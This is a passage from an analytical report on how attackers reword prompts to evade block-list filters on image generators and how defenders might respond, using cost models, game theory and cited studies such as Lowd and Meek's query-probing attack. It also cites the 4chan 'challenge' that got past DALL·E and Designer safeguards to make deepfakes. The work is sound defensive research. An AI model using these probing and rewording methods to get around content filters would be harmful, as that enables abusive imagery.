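Li and Vorobeychik also found a reason to use a larger vocabulary. Designers of ordinary classifiers often drop words that add little accuracy, which keeps the classifier from fitting chance patterns in its training data. When the researchers simulated attackers, the classifier needed more words to reach its lowest error. The filter doesn't check dropped words, so an attacker can freely use them in place of words it does check. Their more elaborate method, which explicitly weights each kind of error, kept more words as they allowed the attacker more attempts.

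Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, used groups differently, replacing every word in a text with a code for its group before passing the text to the classifier. If "film" and "movie" share a code, swapping one for the other leaves the classifier's input unchanged, so it cannot change the classification.

They tested this on film reviews, which a classifier had to sort into positive and negative. BERT, a widely used language model, got 92.3 percent right on unaltered reviews and 40.7 percent after one synonym attack. With the encoding, it got 89.5 percent right on unaltered reviews and 89.3 percent after the attack. An older type of network fell from 87.3 to 2.2 percent without the encoding, and from 86.8 to 77.3 percent with it. The attack figures come from samples of only 200 texts each.

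The second network lost some accuracy even though a swap within a group should change nothing, probably because synonyms do not fall into tidy groups. One word can be close to a second, and the second to a third, while the first and third have little in common. Grouping all three treats unrelated words as the same, but splitting them up leaves an attacker a synonym in another group. Wang and colleagues found that widening the groups improved protection up to a point, then reduced it as words with different meanings began to share codes. Accuracy on unaltered reviews also fell slightly as the groups grew.

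### A guarantee for the words in the table

Besides using groups with hard borders, a defender can get a guarantee from the method in *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020), which works with almost any text classifier. The method starts with a table of synonyms for each word and assumes the attacker can replace every word in a text with any of its listed synonyms. Even a short text allows far too many combinations to check one by one.

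Their method makes many variants of the text by replacing each word w with a random word from a larger set of related words, P(w). It classifies each variant and returns the most common verdict. If the attacker swaps w for a synonym w′, the replacements come from P(w′) instead. But P(w) and P(w′) contain mostly the same words, so most of the variants could have come from either text.

Let r(w) be the smallest share of P(w) that also belongs to the set of any listed synonym of w. Ye, Gong and Liu proved that no allowed combination of swaps can change the share of variants receiving a given verdict by more than

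q = 1 − r(w₁) · r(w₂) · … · r(wₙ).

At worst, the leading verdict loses q and the runner-up gains q, so the attacker cannot change the result if the lead is more than 2q.

Suppose a prompt has two words with listed synonyms, and their overlaps are 0.95 and 0.90. Then q = 1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145. If the filter blocks 90 percent of the variants and passes 10 percent, the lead is 0.80. This is more than 2q = 0.29, so the filter blocks every allowed rewording. A prompt with 20 such words, each with an overlap of 0.95, has a q of about 0.64. The lead would have to exceed 1.28, but it can't be more than 1, so the method can't certify that prompt, although the attack may still fail. The method estimates the shares from a sample, which leaves a small chance of error that the user can choose, such as 1 percent.

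On film reviews, an attack cut ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91 percent to 20.1 percent. With the new method, BERT was correct and certified on 87.35 percent of reviews, so no attack confined to the table could lower its accuracy below that. On Amazon reviews, a harder task, a simpler network reached only 24.92 percent. *CluCERT* (2025) adapts the approach to large language models.

This guarantee also has a drawback that grows with the number of words. Ye and colleagues varied the maximum size of the sets P(w) and tested a simpler network on the film reviews.

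| Maximum words per set | Correct on unaltered reviews | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

Larger sets overlap more, which makes certification easier, but they also obscure the text's meaning. With 1,000 words per set, the network could certify nearly all of its correct predictions, but it made far fewer of them.

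These guarantees cover only substitutions in the table. In the running example, suppose the table groups K with S1 and S2. A certificate that the filter blocks a prompt under any swap among those three words would be correct, but the attacker would use S3 instead. The table therefore has to be as complete as the block list had to be. Ye and colleagues left attacks with words outside the table to future work. The gap is wider for image prompts, because a table of words with similar meanings would not normally include the "visual synonyms" that OpenAI reported for DALL·E 3.

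The tables are also poor guides to meaning. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements that a published attack had made in news articles using WordNet, the database Dalvi and colleagues used for their spam experiment. Only 20.2 percent were synonyms in the sense the article intended. Another 75.4 percent were synonyms of the word in a different sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in a favourable film review. This adds to the doubt about how many of the reworded spam messages would still have worked as advertisements.

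Lists built from word embeddings, which place words near each other if people use them in similar contexts, did worse. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest candidates included about one WordNet synonym on average, usually for the wrong sense of the word. The two defences above use the same kind of embedding, but their cut-offs keep only closer words. A defender who copied the 30 nearest candidates for each word into a block list would add many entries that no attacker would use.

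### The price no filter can avoid

Replacing a crude filter with a perfect one would remove only part of the defender's loss. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) works out the part that would remain. Its argument starts with a harmful input and an innocent one that can both end up as the same text. A classifier must give that text a single verdict, so it gets at most one of the two right.

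To turn this into a bound, match each harmful input with a different innocent one. A match costs 0 if the two can become the same input and 1 if they cannot. Let C be the lowest average cost of any complete matching. When the two classes are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can achieve is

(1 − C) / 2.

Suppose there are 10 harmful and 10 innocent inputs, and the best matching has 4 pairs that can become identical. Then C is 0.6, and every classifier makes at least 4 mistakes in 20, an error rate of 0.2. Some classifier achieves this rate, so the bound can't be improved. The general theorem covers continuous data, where the matching becomes a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of finding the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) develops the same approach further.

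Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for pairs of image classes, such as handwritten 3s and 7s, with an attacker who could alter each picture by a limited amount. Classifiers trained to resist such attacks had error rates above the bound, and the gap widened as the attacker was allowed larger changes. Current filters for image prompts may have a similar gap, but nobody appears to have computed the bound for prompts, which would require knowing which rewordings still produce the forbidden picture.

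The running example shows what the bound could mean for a prompt filter, though this application is the report's own. Innocent users don't disguise their prompts, so an overlap occurs only when an attacker can send exactly what an innocent user would. In the extreme case, each of the 100 attackers could get the picture, at a cost below 10, by copying any of the 2,000 innocent prompts that contain S3. If a fixed filter passes even one of those prompts, all 100 attackers can use it, and the operator loses 100. If the filter blocks them all, the operator loses 200. In this case, no fixed filter that reads only the prompt can do better than having no filter, however well it understands language.

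The real overlap is probably much smaller, because the rest of an attacker's prompt usually contains some clue that it is an attack. If only 30 of the attackers could copy an innocent prompt and still get their picture, the lowest possible loss would be 30. The best block list would still have a loss of 100 against the same attackers, because it checks only for S3, not the words around it.

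## What changes when rewording is expensive?

If copying an innocent prompt cost those attackers 12 instead of less than 10, none of them would do it, and the operator could leave S3 off the list. The case against a fixed list therefore depends on rewording having a low cost. A worse picture, hours of work, fees or the risk of losing an account can all raise that cost, but it may be negative for people who enjoy getting past a filter.

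### Doubling every cost

This example doubles what each of the four substitutes costs the attacker, so S1, S2, S3 and S4 now cost 2, 6, 12 and 24. As before, a picture is worth 10, every attacker knows the list, and the operator loses 1 for each harmful request that succeeds and 0.1 for each blocked innocent prompt.

| Words on the list | Loss at the original costs | Cheapest word that passes, at doubled costs | Loss at doubled costs |
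|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | K, at 0 | 100 |
| K | 110 | S1, at 2 | 110 |
| K, S1 | 115 | S2, at 6 | 115 |
| K, S1, S2 | 135 | S3, at 12 | 35 |
| K, S1, S2, S3 | 235 | S4, at 24 | 235 |

With K, S1 and S2 listed, the attacker's next option is S3, which now costs more than the picture is worth, so all 100 attackers give up. The operator loses 35 from 350 blocked innocent prompts, compared with 100 with no filter. At the original costs, no list was worth having, because stopping the attackers meant listing S3 and blocking 2,000 more innocent prompts.

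The operator's loss falls in steps as rewording costs rise. If the original costs rise by half, nothing changes, because S3 then costs 9 and the attackers still use it. They stop using S3 when costs reach five thirds of their original level, because it then costs 10. At ten thirds of the original level, S2 also costs 10, so the operator needs to list only K and S1 and loses 15. At ten times the original level, the operator needs to list only K and loses 10.

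Halving the value of the picture, G, would change the attackers' choices in the same way as doubling their costs, because an attack is worthwhile when c_B(p)/G < 1 and either change doubles that ratio. An hour of work may therefore deter one person but not another who values the picture more. An image checker that stops half the pictures has the same effect as doubling costs, since it cuts the average value of an attempt from 10 to 5.

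### A test that rules out rewording

Dalvi and colleagues compare costs with gains in a similar way in their Lemma 4.1, the quick test for messages that are not worth disguising. In the notation used earlier, the lemma is:

if the maximum of Δ(i, v) / Wᵢ(xᵢ, v) over all edits is less than gap(x) / G, then A(x) = x.

The left side is the largest drop in log odds per unit of cost that any edit achieves. The right side is the drop per unit of cost that the spammer would need to close the gap with a budget of G.

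Let r be the best rate on the left. Edits with a total cost of w can lower the log odds by at most r × w. The spammer gains only if w is less than G, so the log odds fall by less than r × G, which is smaller than the gap. The filter would still block the message, so the spammer has no reason to change it.

The earlier message with a gap of 3.0 allowed three edits, which cost 1, 2 and 3 and lowered the log odds by 1.2, 1.6 and 3.0. Their rates are 1.2, 0.8 and 1.0, so r is 1.2. If G is 2, the spammer needs a rate of 1.5, which is above r, so by the lemma the message stays unchanged. If G is 2.8, the required rate is about 1.07, which is below r, so the lemma doesn't settle the case. The spammer still wouldn't disguise the message, because the cheapest disguise costs 3. A required rate below r therefore doesn't prove that a disguise is worthwhile.

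This report adapts the lemma to block lists, which have no log odds, by counting matches instead. Suppose a prompt contains m listed strings, all of which the attacker has to remove. If no edit removes more than r matches per unit of cost, removing them all costs at least m/r. When r is less than m/G, that cost exceeds the attacker's gain, G, so rewording isn't worthwhile.

For a prompt with one listed word, this only repeats the criterion that every way of removing the word must cost more than G. It is more informative when a prompt contains several listed words. Suppose a scene calls for three, replacing any one of them costs at least 4, and G is 10. Then r is 0.25 and m/G is 0.3, so the attacker gives up. A single replacement could cost less than G, but replacing all three words costs at least 12, which is more than G.

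The guarantee fails if one change can replace three separate edits. If the attacker can remove all the matches by rewriting the whole sentence at a cost of 5, r is 0.6 and the test no longer rules out the attack. Adding up the costs of separate edits is reasonable when a spammer adds words one by one, but less so for a prompt, where one new description can replace several words.

### What an attacker pays for

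The most direct drawback of rewording is a worse result. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer won't change an email so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. Similarly, a user who wants an image of a particular person can reword the prompt much less than one who would accept any violent scene.

Attackers also face costs unrelated to the picture. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) divides these into initial costs, which are incurred once, and ongoing costs, which rise with the number of attacks. Initial costs include studying the target, buying hardware and collecting data. Ongoing costs include computing time and any fee the provider charges per query. A failed attack can also carry a penalty, because it may help the defender recognise the attacker later.

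If an attack succeeds with probability s, the attacker's average payoff from one attempt in their model is

s × R − (1 − s) × F − O,

where R is the reward for success, F the penalty for failure and O the ongoing cost. Rearranging this shows that an attempt is worthwhile only if s is greater than (O + F) / (R + F). With a reward of 10, an ongoing cost of 1 and no penalty, a success rate above 10 percent is enough. A penalty of 5 raises the required rate to 40 percent. A fee per picture therefore matters most when a rewording works only occasionally.

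Initial costs deter people who want one picture far more than people who want many. Suppose finding a usable substitute costs 60, each use costs 2 and each picture is worth 10. One picture would cost 62, and seven would cost 74 but be worth only 70. Eight would cost 76 and be worth 80, so the effort is worthwhile only for someone who wants at least eight. *Universally Unfiltered and Unseen* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in tests on one consumer graphics card, reusing earlier work cut the preparation time for each prompt to under 3 minutes, from 13 or more with methods that start afresh.

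Once an attacker has put in the initial effort, it no longer affects the decision. Samsinger and colleagues build this into their game, where an adversary who prepares an attack and then decides against it does not recover the effort. In the example, a person who already has the substitute compares only the 2 for another use with the 10 for another picture. The same is true of anyone who gets the substitute from someone else, so a high initial effort protects the service only while the people who found the substitute keep it to themselves.

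### When evasion is the fun part

Some people share ways past a filter because beating it is their goal. In late January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread widely on social media. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reported that the social network analysis company Graphika had traced them to the forum 4chan. Users there treated making such images as a kind of game, and one thread encouraged them to get around the safeguards of tools including DALL·E and Microsoft Designer. According to Bloomberg Law's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024), the users had been holding daily competitions for weeks.

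The players also had an audience. A *New York Times* article stored in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about harm from AI, describes forum members complimenting one another's pictures and asking for the prompts behind them. The case is better evidence about motives than about any one filter, because OpenAI said that the Swift images had not come from ChatGPT or its programming interface, and Microsoft was still investigating.

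Milder versions of the motive are common. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week in 2024. About 28 percent had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused, or roughly two thirds of those who had met a refusal. They cited entertainment (121 mentions), testing the limits (129) and wanting the information (120) about equally often, and some gave more than one reason.

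These figures are self-reported, concern chatbots instead of image generators, and include harmless requests. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood. *Summon a Demon and Bind it* (2023) also concerns language models. It reports interviews with people who try to make these models misbehave. They mentioned curiosity, fun and the attention that a good result attracts online, and one estimated that 100,000 people had seen a post.

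If people enjoy the search whether or not it succeeds, their pleasure lowers W. With an effort of 1 and a pleasure of 3, W is −2, and such a person would play even if the picture were worthless to them. Pleasure that comes only from winning raises G instead. At the original values of W, listing K, S1, S2 and S3 stopped everyone, but an attacker who gets another 3 from beating the filter has a G of 13 and uses S4, where W is 12.

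Dalvi and colleagues exclude negative costs because they assume that changing a feature always costs something. The earlier proof that a longer list never lowers the cost of evasion also takes W as given. If attackers enjoy beating a harder filter more, a new entry could raise both the cost of the next substitute and the pleasure of finding it. Cristina López G., an analyst at Graphika, said that the 4chan users saw new restrictions as one more obstacle to defeat, according to The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from AI challenge, report says* (2024). That suggests the restrictions did not deter them, but it does not show that stricter filters led to more attempts.

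### Moving the boundary in advance

Most people do consider how much effort a change takes, and a defender who can estimate how much they will make can allow for it in advance. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues studied this problem in *Strategic Classification* (2015) for decisions such as school admissions. In their game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier, and a player called Contestant then decides whether to alter the input. Jury wants to classify people as they were before any change. Contestant scores 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any change. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, so Contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2.

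Their example starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy more. Suppose the school wants pupils from homes with more than 100 books, and parents will buy up to 39 extra books to get a place. If the school requires 100 books, families with as few as 61 can get in. If it requires 140, a family with 101 books can buy 39 more and get in, but a family with 100 would need 40. The higher requirement offsets the most books parents will buy, so the school admits exactly the pupils it wanted. However, families with 101 to 139 books have to buy more to qualify.

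Hardt and colleagues proved that a similar shift is close to optimal whenever costs are "separable", which roughly means that the cost of a change depends on how far it moves someone along a single scale shared by everyone. Their algorithm tries a set of thresholds on labelled examples and keeps the one that makes the fewest errors after Contestant has responded. They tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, with costs meant to reflect the revenue a spammer loses by changing a review. The algorithm did better than a standard classifier even when the assumed costs were substantially wrong and spammers altered their reviews only a little.

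For a block list, shifting the boundary means blocking K and every substitute that costs less than G. With doubled costs, the list is K, S1 and S2. This application of the idea is the report's own, and it has two weaknesses. Attackers who want different pictures will rank the same substitutes differently, so there may be no single scale along which to move the boundary. Without such a scale, the calculation becomes much harder. Hardt and colleagues proved that, for general costs, even closely approximating the best classifier is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding local optima, which are classifiers that no small adjustment would improve. No fast method can always find one unless two classes of problem that most computer scientists believe to be different are in fact the same.

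The other weakness concerns people who should be accepted. A family with 120 books can buy enough books to be accepted, but an innocent user who writes S2 can get past the list only by rewording the prompt. The earlier tests of reworded benign prompts suggest that many such prompts would lose part of their meaning.

### The risk of losing an account

In *Strategic Classification*, the defender can only choose the classifier. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) lets the defender also check claims and punish lies. In its example, a loan applicant who falls short can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or exaggerate their assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught leaves the applicant 2 worse off than being accepted. If the lender catches 5 percent of false claims, lying costs 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3 on average, so the applicant lies. If it catches 40 percent,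 lying costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

Someone who wants a forbidden picture usually has no honest way to get it, so the alternative to evasion is giving up. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti allow for this too. Adapted to a prompt filter, their condition means that an attacker gives up when

p × (G + L) ≥ G − c_B(p),

where p is the chance of being caught after passing the filter and L is the value of the account. Someone who is caught loses both the picture and the account. With only K listed and the original costs, G is 10 and c_B(p) is 1, so the right side is 9. If the operator catches 10 percent of evasions, it deters only people whose accounts are worth at least 80 to them. If it catches 30 percent, an account worth 20 is enough. To deter people with free, disposable accounts, it would have to catch 90 percent.

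The people with the least to lose are therefore the last to stop. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti proved that a defender who checks everyone at the same rate often does best by tolerating them, because the burden of catching enough of them outweighs the benefit. An image service could also make accounts more valuable, for example by requiring payment or proof of identity, though that would burden innocent users too.

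The threat works only if something other than the list detects the evasion. An attacker who anticipates the filter never sends a matching prompt, so a rule that closes accounts after several matches doesn't affect them. It would catch people who type K without thinking or test the filter by trial and error, along with innocent users whose ordinary words are on the list. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti found that when checks sometimes lead to false accusations, welfare is highest at the lowest level of checking that still deters cheating. They also found that a firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts that harm prefers lighter penalties and more checks.

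### What the attacker cannot give up

The strongest entries on a list would be expressions that an attacker can't remove, however much effort they put in. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for equivalent features in malicious PDF files. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would stop the file from doing harm. For example, a file that attacks a computer through a script needs a component that runs the script, but doesn't need an author's name.

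One detector they studied used 6,087 features, of which they identified 8 as conserved. They tested it with an attack program that altered 100 malicious files and checked that the altered files still worked. The detector caught 16. The researchers then retrained it on simulated attacks in which the attacker could alter any feature, with a penalty for changes, and it caught 62. When they instead barred the simulated attacker from altering the 8 conserved features, it caught 87, with hardly any loss of accuracy on ordinary files.

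Ordinary statistics would not have found the conserved features. When the researchers used a standard method to select the 8 most useful features, only 3 were conserved. A feature can be essential to an attack but also common in harmless files, so it does little to tell the two apart. Other features, such as a missing author's name, may be good signs of malware only because attackers haven't bothered to change them.

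Using only the conserved features did not solve the problem either. A detector that used just those 8 caught all 100 disguised files but was worse at separating ordinary malicious files from harmless ones. The researchers also wrote an attack that exploited the way another detector read files, and it always evaded a version of that detector that used only conserved features. The harmful component was still in the file, but the detector no longer recognised it. A version that kept all the features and used the conserved ones to guide training still caught 98 percent.

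Tong and colleagues suggest that links and attachments might be conserved features of spam. Hardt and colleagues use the same example, since a message meant to spread malware is useless without the link. Few words in an image prompt are as essential. Someone who wants a bloody scene needs blood in the picture, but doesn't need any particular word in the prompt.

Names come closer to being a conserved feature, because a fake photograph of a politician is useless if nobody recognises the politician. OpenAI told CBS News that ChatGPT refuses requests that name a public figure. Tests by Hoag and colleagues suggest that a name is valuable to the attacker but not indispensable. Named prompts produced a recognisable subject nearly twice as often as descriptions did. If those averages held for every attempt, a recognisable picture would take nearly four tries without the name instead of two. The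 extra tries are enough to deter some people, but they don't make the attack fail, as removing a conserved feature would.

How hard a prompt is to reword also depends on its subject. A logo may be easier to describe than a face, which would fit the finding that Zhang and colleagues' attacks worked less well with politicians. Exact text may also be a conserved feature. Someone forging a certificate needs the right name on it, and the generator has to get that name from somewhere. But such text is often harmless in itself, so it would be of little use on a block list.

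### Attackers whom high costs do not stop

Higher substitution costs deter the least motivated attackers first. In the earlier case, where pictures were worth between 2 and 15 to different people, doubling the costs reduces the operator's lowest possible loss from 65 to 45. With K, S1 and S2 listed, the only harmful requests that still succeed are the 10 worth 15 each, because S3 costs 12. Listing S3 would stop those and save the operator 10, but it would add a loss of 200 from blocked innocent prompts. An attacker who gains 100 from a picture would still find S4 well worth using at a cost of 24. A propagandist or blackmailer may value one convincing picture that highly, and may be able to spread the initial cost over several.

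Attackers can also avoid the filter altogether. If someone can get the same picture elsewhere at a cost of c₀, they will never accept a higher cost to get past a particular service's filter. Suppose a picture is worth 15 to the attacker, getting past the list costs at least 12, and making the picture elsewhere costs 8. The attacker will make it elsewhere, and the service will either have blocked the request or never have received it.

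Models that people run on their own computers provide such an alternative. According to Graphika's *abusing athletes*, 4chan users made and shared sexual images of several female athletes during the 2026 Winter Olympics, including the American skier Mikaela Shiffrin. They used unmoderated local models and downloadable files that adapt a model to a particular subject. Setting up such a model takes equipment and some skill, but most of the expense and effort comes at the start, and each further picture takes little of either. No operator checks the prompts against a list.

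## Does it help to hide, randomise or update the list?

An operator can make its filter harder to predict by keeping the list secret, blocking matches only some of the time, or revising the list as attackers adapt. It still can't control what people generate on their own computers. Most of the calculations so far assumed that attackers know the list, every match is refused, and the entries never change. The calculations for the running example below are this report's own.

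### Learning from refusals

In 2005, Lowd and Meek asked how much an attacker can achieve by watching what a filter accepts and rejects. Their attacker doesn't know the rule, but starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The attacker can then submit any other message, called a query, and see the verdict. The goal is to find a message that passes and serves the attacker's purpose nearly as well as any passing message could, which doesn't require reconstructing the filter.

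Lowd and Meek call a class of filters "k-learnable" if some method always finds a passing message that costs at most k times the minimum. The number of queries the method needs must grow no faster than polynomially with the number of features and the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages. If k is 2 and the minimum cost is 10, the attacker is sure to find a passing message that costs 20 or less.

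Their main results concern linear classifiers such as naive Bayes, which add up a weight for each feature and block a message when the total exceeds a threshold. If the features can vary continuously, an attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. Costs and weights both add up across features, so the best disguise changes only the feature that lowers the total most per unit of cost.

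Word-based filters are harder to reverse-engineer, because a word is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek proved that deciding whether a given word ever affects the verdict is NP-hard. They also proved that these filters are 2-learnable when every change counts equally. This means an attacker can efficiently find a disguise that needs at most twice as many changes as the best one, without fully understanding the filter.

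Some filters do resist this kind of search. If a filter passes only two messages and the attacker starts with the worse one, finding the other can take exponentially many queries. But a mail or image service couldn't use a filter that blocks nearly everything.

Lowd and Meek trained two linear spam filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages labelled by their recipients. One was naive Bayes and the other a maximum entropy model, which also weights words but learns the weights differently. Both used almost 290,000 features and blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail. The simulated attacker could change only words from a fixed vocabulary, and Lowd and Meek measured each attack by the number of words changed. They ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and vocabulary.

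| Filter | Attacker's vocabulary | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
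| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

Even the worst disguise needed only 1.5 times the minimum number of word changes, well within the theoretical limit of 2. The number of queries varied far more, and the longest search took almost 6.5 million. The table leaves out the 16.3 percent of naive Bayes runs and 27.6 percent of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker never found a word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek thought that a real attacker could usually get past this by starting from a different pair of messages. They concluded that the method was practical, although they had designed it to be easy to analyse rather than to save queries.

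### What secrecy adds to the attacker's costs

A secret block list is easier to learn than either of these filters, because it checks each string separately. An attacker who can think of m acceptable substitutes needs at most m queries to find one that passes, or to learn that none does.

Secrecy can still raise the attacker's total cost. Suppose the operator lists K, S1 and S2, which have their original costs of 0, 1 and 3, and leaves out S3, which costs 6. An attacker who knows the list uses S3 first and gains 10 − 6 = 4. One who doesn't know it might try the words in order of cost. The three refused attempts cost 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 and S3 costs another 6, so the total cost equals the picture's value of 10 and the attacker gains nothing.

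Someone who foresaw all three refusals would have no reason to start. But an attacker who has already been refused three times can't recover the 4, so S3 is worth trying if they think it has more than a 60 percent chance of passing. Secrecy therefore deters people who expect a long search more than those who expect the next attempt to succeed.

Charging for each query increases this effect. Lowd and Meek count queries but don't include them in the attacker's costs. If every submission costs 0.5, the attacker who knows the list pays 0.5 and still gains 3.5, while the one who has to search pays for four submissions and loses 2. At an invented price of one cent per query, the median searches in the spam experiment would have cost between $90 and $2,610. Innocent users would have to pay the same price per prompt, though.

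The cost of searching, like other initial costs, protects the service only until someone shares the answer. If the first attacker tells the other 99 about S3, the refusal cost of 4 averages 0.04 per picture.

Lowd and Meek left open how well their method would work against a filter with noisy answers.

### Why a predictable rule doesn't settle down

The running example has no equilibrium if both sides choose at the same time and the operator must either always block a word or never block it. If all 100 attackers write K, the operator's best response is to list K, which adds a loss of 10 from false positives but prevents a loss of 100. The attackers would then rather write S1. If they all write S1 or all write S2, the operator lists only that word, and they go back to K. If they write S3, listing it would add a loss of 200, so the operator lists nothing. The attackers then do better with K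 than with a substitute, so they return to K.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind for image recognition. The defender chooses a classifier, and the attacker can alter each picture slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. The attacker is penalised according to either how many pictures they alter or how much they alter them. With either penalty, the game has no equilibrium in which both players use deterministic strategies.

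The proof depends on the fact that a penalised attacker alters only pictures close enough to the classifier's boundary to cross it. This removes one class of pictures from a strip beside the boundary. The defender's best response is to assign the strip to the other class, and then the old attack is no longer the best one. Without a penalty, the attacker loses nothing by altering every picture, including those that can't cross, and an equilibrium can exist.

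Pinot and colleagues then showed that a defender can always improve on a deterministic classifier by randomising. The defender works out the best attack on the original classifier and finds a second classifier that responds best to that attack. For each picture, the defender uses the original with a suitably high probability and the second otherwise. An attack designed for one often fails against the other. In a small example, 8 attacks succeed against the original classifier. Retraining it reduces the number to 7, while mixing two classifiers reduces the average to 6.5.

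They also tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, against attacks that took the randomisation into account. An ordinary classifier got 88 percent of unaltered pictures right and none of the attacked ones. A classifier trained on attacked pictures got 83 percent of unaltered pictures and 42 percent of attacked ones right, while the mixture got 80 percent and 55 percent. The researchers warned that the mixture had no certified guarantee, so a better attack might lower its score.

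These theorems concern small numerical changes to pictures, so they don't automatically apply to words. Pinot and colleagues also left open whether their game has an equilibrium when both players randomise. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) took up that question. For prompts, such an equilibrium exists by Nash's theorem, because the number of possible prompts is finite.

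### Blocking a word some of the time

Suppose the attacker can make only one attempt. They use a substitute that costs c, and the filter blocks it with probability q. A picture is worth G, and a blocked attempt carries a penalty d, such as a temporary suspension. The attempt is worth

(1 − q) × G − q × d − c.

The attacker gives up if this is zero or less. Rearranging gives the lowest probability of blocking that deters the attacker:

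q ≥ (G − c) / (G + d).

The less a substitute is worth to the attacker, therefore, the less often the filter needs to block it. But a fixed list always blocks every entry, even one that the attacker finds barely worthwhile. The table gives the probabilities for the running example, where G is 10.

| Word | Cost to the attacker | Innocent prompts containing it | Blocking needed if d = 0 | Blocking needed if d = 5 |
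|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 100 | 100% | 67% |
| S1 | 1 | 50 | 90% | 60% |
| S2 | 3 | 200 | 70% | 47% |
| S3 | 6 | 2,000 | 40% | 27% |
| S4 | 12 | not needed | 0% | 0% |

With no penalty, the filter blocks 1,085 innocent prompts on average, and the operator's loss is 108.5. That is less than half the loss of 235 from the fixed list that also stops every attacker, but more than the loss of 100 with no filter. With a penalty of 5, the filter blocks about 723 innocent prompts and the loss falls to 72.3. Randomising can therefore make deterrence worthwhile where a fixed list could not, though the calculation leaves out the harm the penalty does to innocent people.

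Without a penalty, the operator can do better still by not trying to deter everyone. Most of the 108.5 comes from blocking S3, which is common in innocent prompts. Suppose the operator never blocks S3, and blocks K 59 percent of the time, S1 50 percent and S2 30 percent. Each of the three substitutes is worth 4 to the attacker, while K is worth 0.41 × 10 = 4.1, so the attackers write K unchanged and 41 succeed. The filter also blocks 144 innocent prompts on average, so the total loss is 41 + 14.4 = 55.4.

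This policy works by making rewording slightly less attractive than risking the obvious word. It requires attackers to know the probabilities and care about a difference of 0.1. If they prefer a guaranteed result, they will use S3, and all 100 requests will succeed.

### Attackers who imitate innocent users

If neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the operator loses this advantage. In the running example's equilibrium with no penalty, the operator blocks K 60 percent of the time, S1 50 percent and S2 30 percent, and never blocks S3. Each of the four words is then worth 4 to an attacker. On average, 10 attackers write K, 5 write S1, 20 write S2 and 65 write S3.

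The operator is willing to randomise because blocking K would prevent a loss of 10 from attackers but add a loss of 10 from false positives. The same balance holds for S1 and S2. Altogether, 85.5 harmful requests succeed and the filter blocks 145 innocent prompts, for a loss of 100, the same as with no filter.

The attackers' choices follow a pattern. They use K, S1 and S2 in the ratio 10 to 5 to 20, and innocent users use the same words in the ratio 100 to 50 to 200. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that attackers behave this way at equilibrium in a related game. Their attacker chooses an attack v with a reward R(v) and pays a detection cost c_d if the defender classifies it as an attack:

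attacker's payoff = R(v) − c_d if detected, and R(v) otherwise.

They first prove that the defender loses nothing by considering only threshold rules, which flag an attack if its reward would be at least some value t. With n possible attacks, this reduces the 2ⁿ possible classifiers to n + 1. Their second theorem describes the equilibria, and they give an algorithm that finds them all. In most cases, the defender must choose the threshold at random, because an attacker who knew it would stay just below it.

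Where the defender randomises, the probability of detection rises from one reward level to the next by the difference in reward divided by c_d, the attacker's penalty for being detected. If one attack brings a reward of 5, the next brings 9 and the penalty is 10, the defender must detect the larger attack 40 percentage points more often, so that the extra risk offsets the extra reward of 4. Wherever detection is uncertain, the attacker uses each attack in proportion to how often innocent people behave the same way.

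Dritsoula and colleagues also proved that the defender's equilibrium strategy guarantees at least the equilibrium payoff, whatever the attacker does. But their model assumes that the attacker keeps the reward even when detected. They say the model does not cover spam filtering, because a blocked message brings the spammer nothing. For the same reason, it does not cover prompt filters. The theorems fit better when a service delivers the picture, reviews it later and closes the account.

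### What a second attempt does

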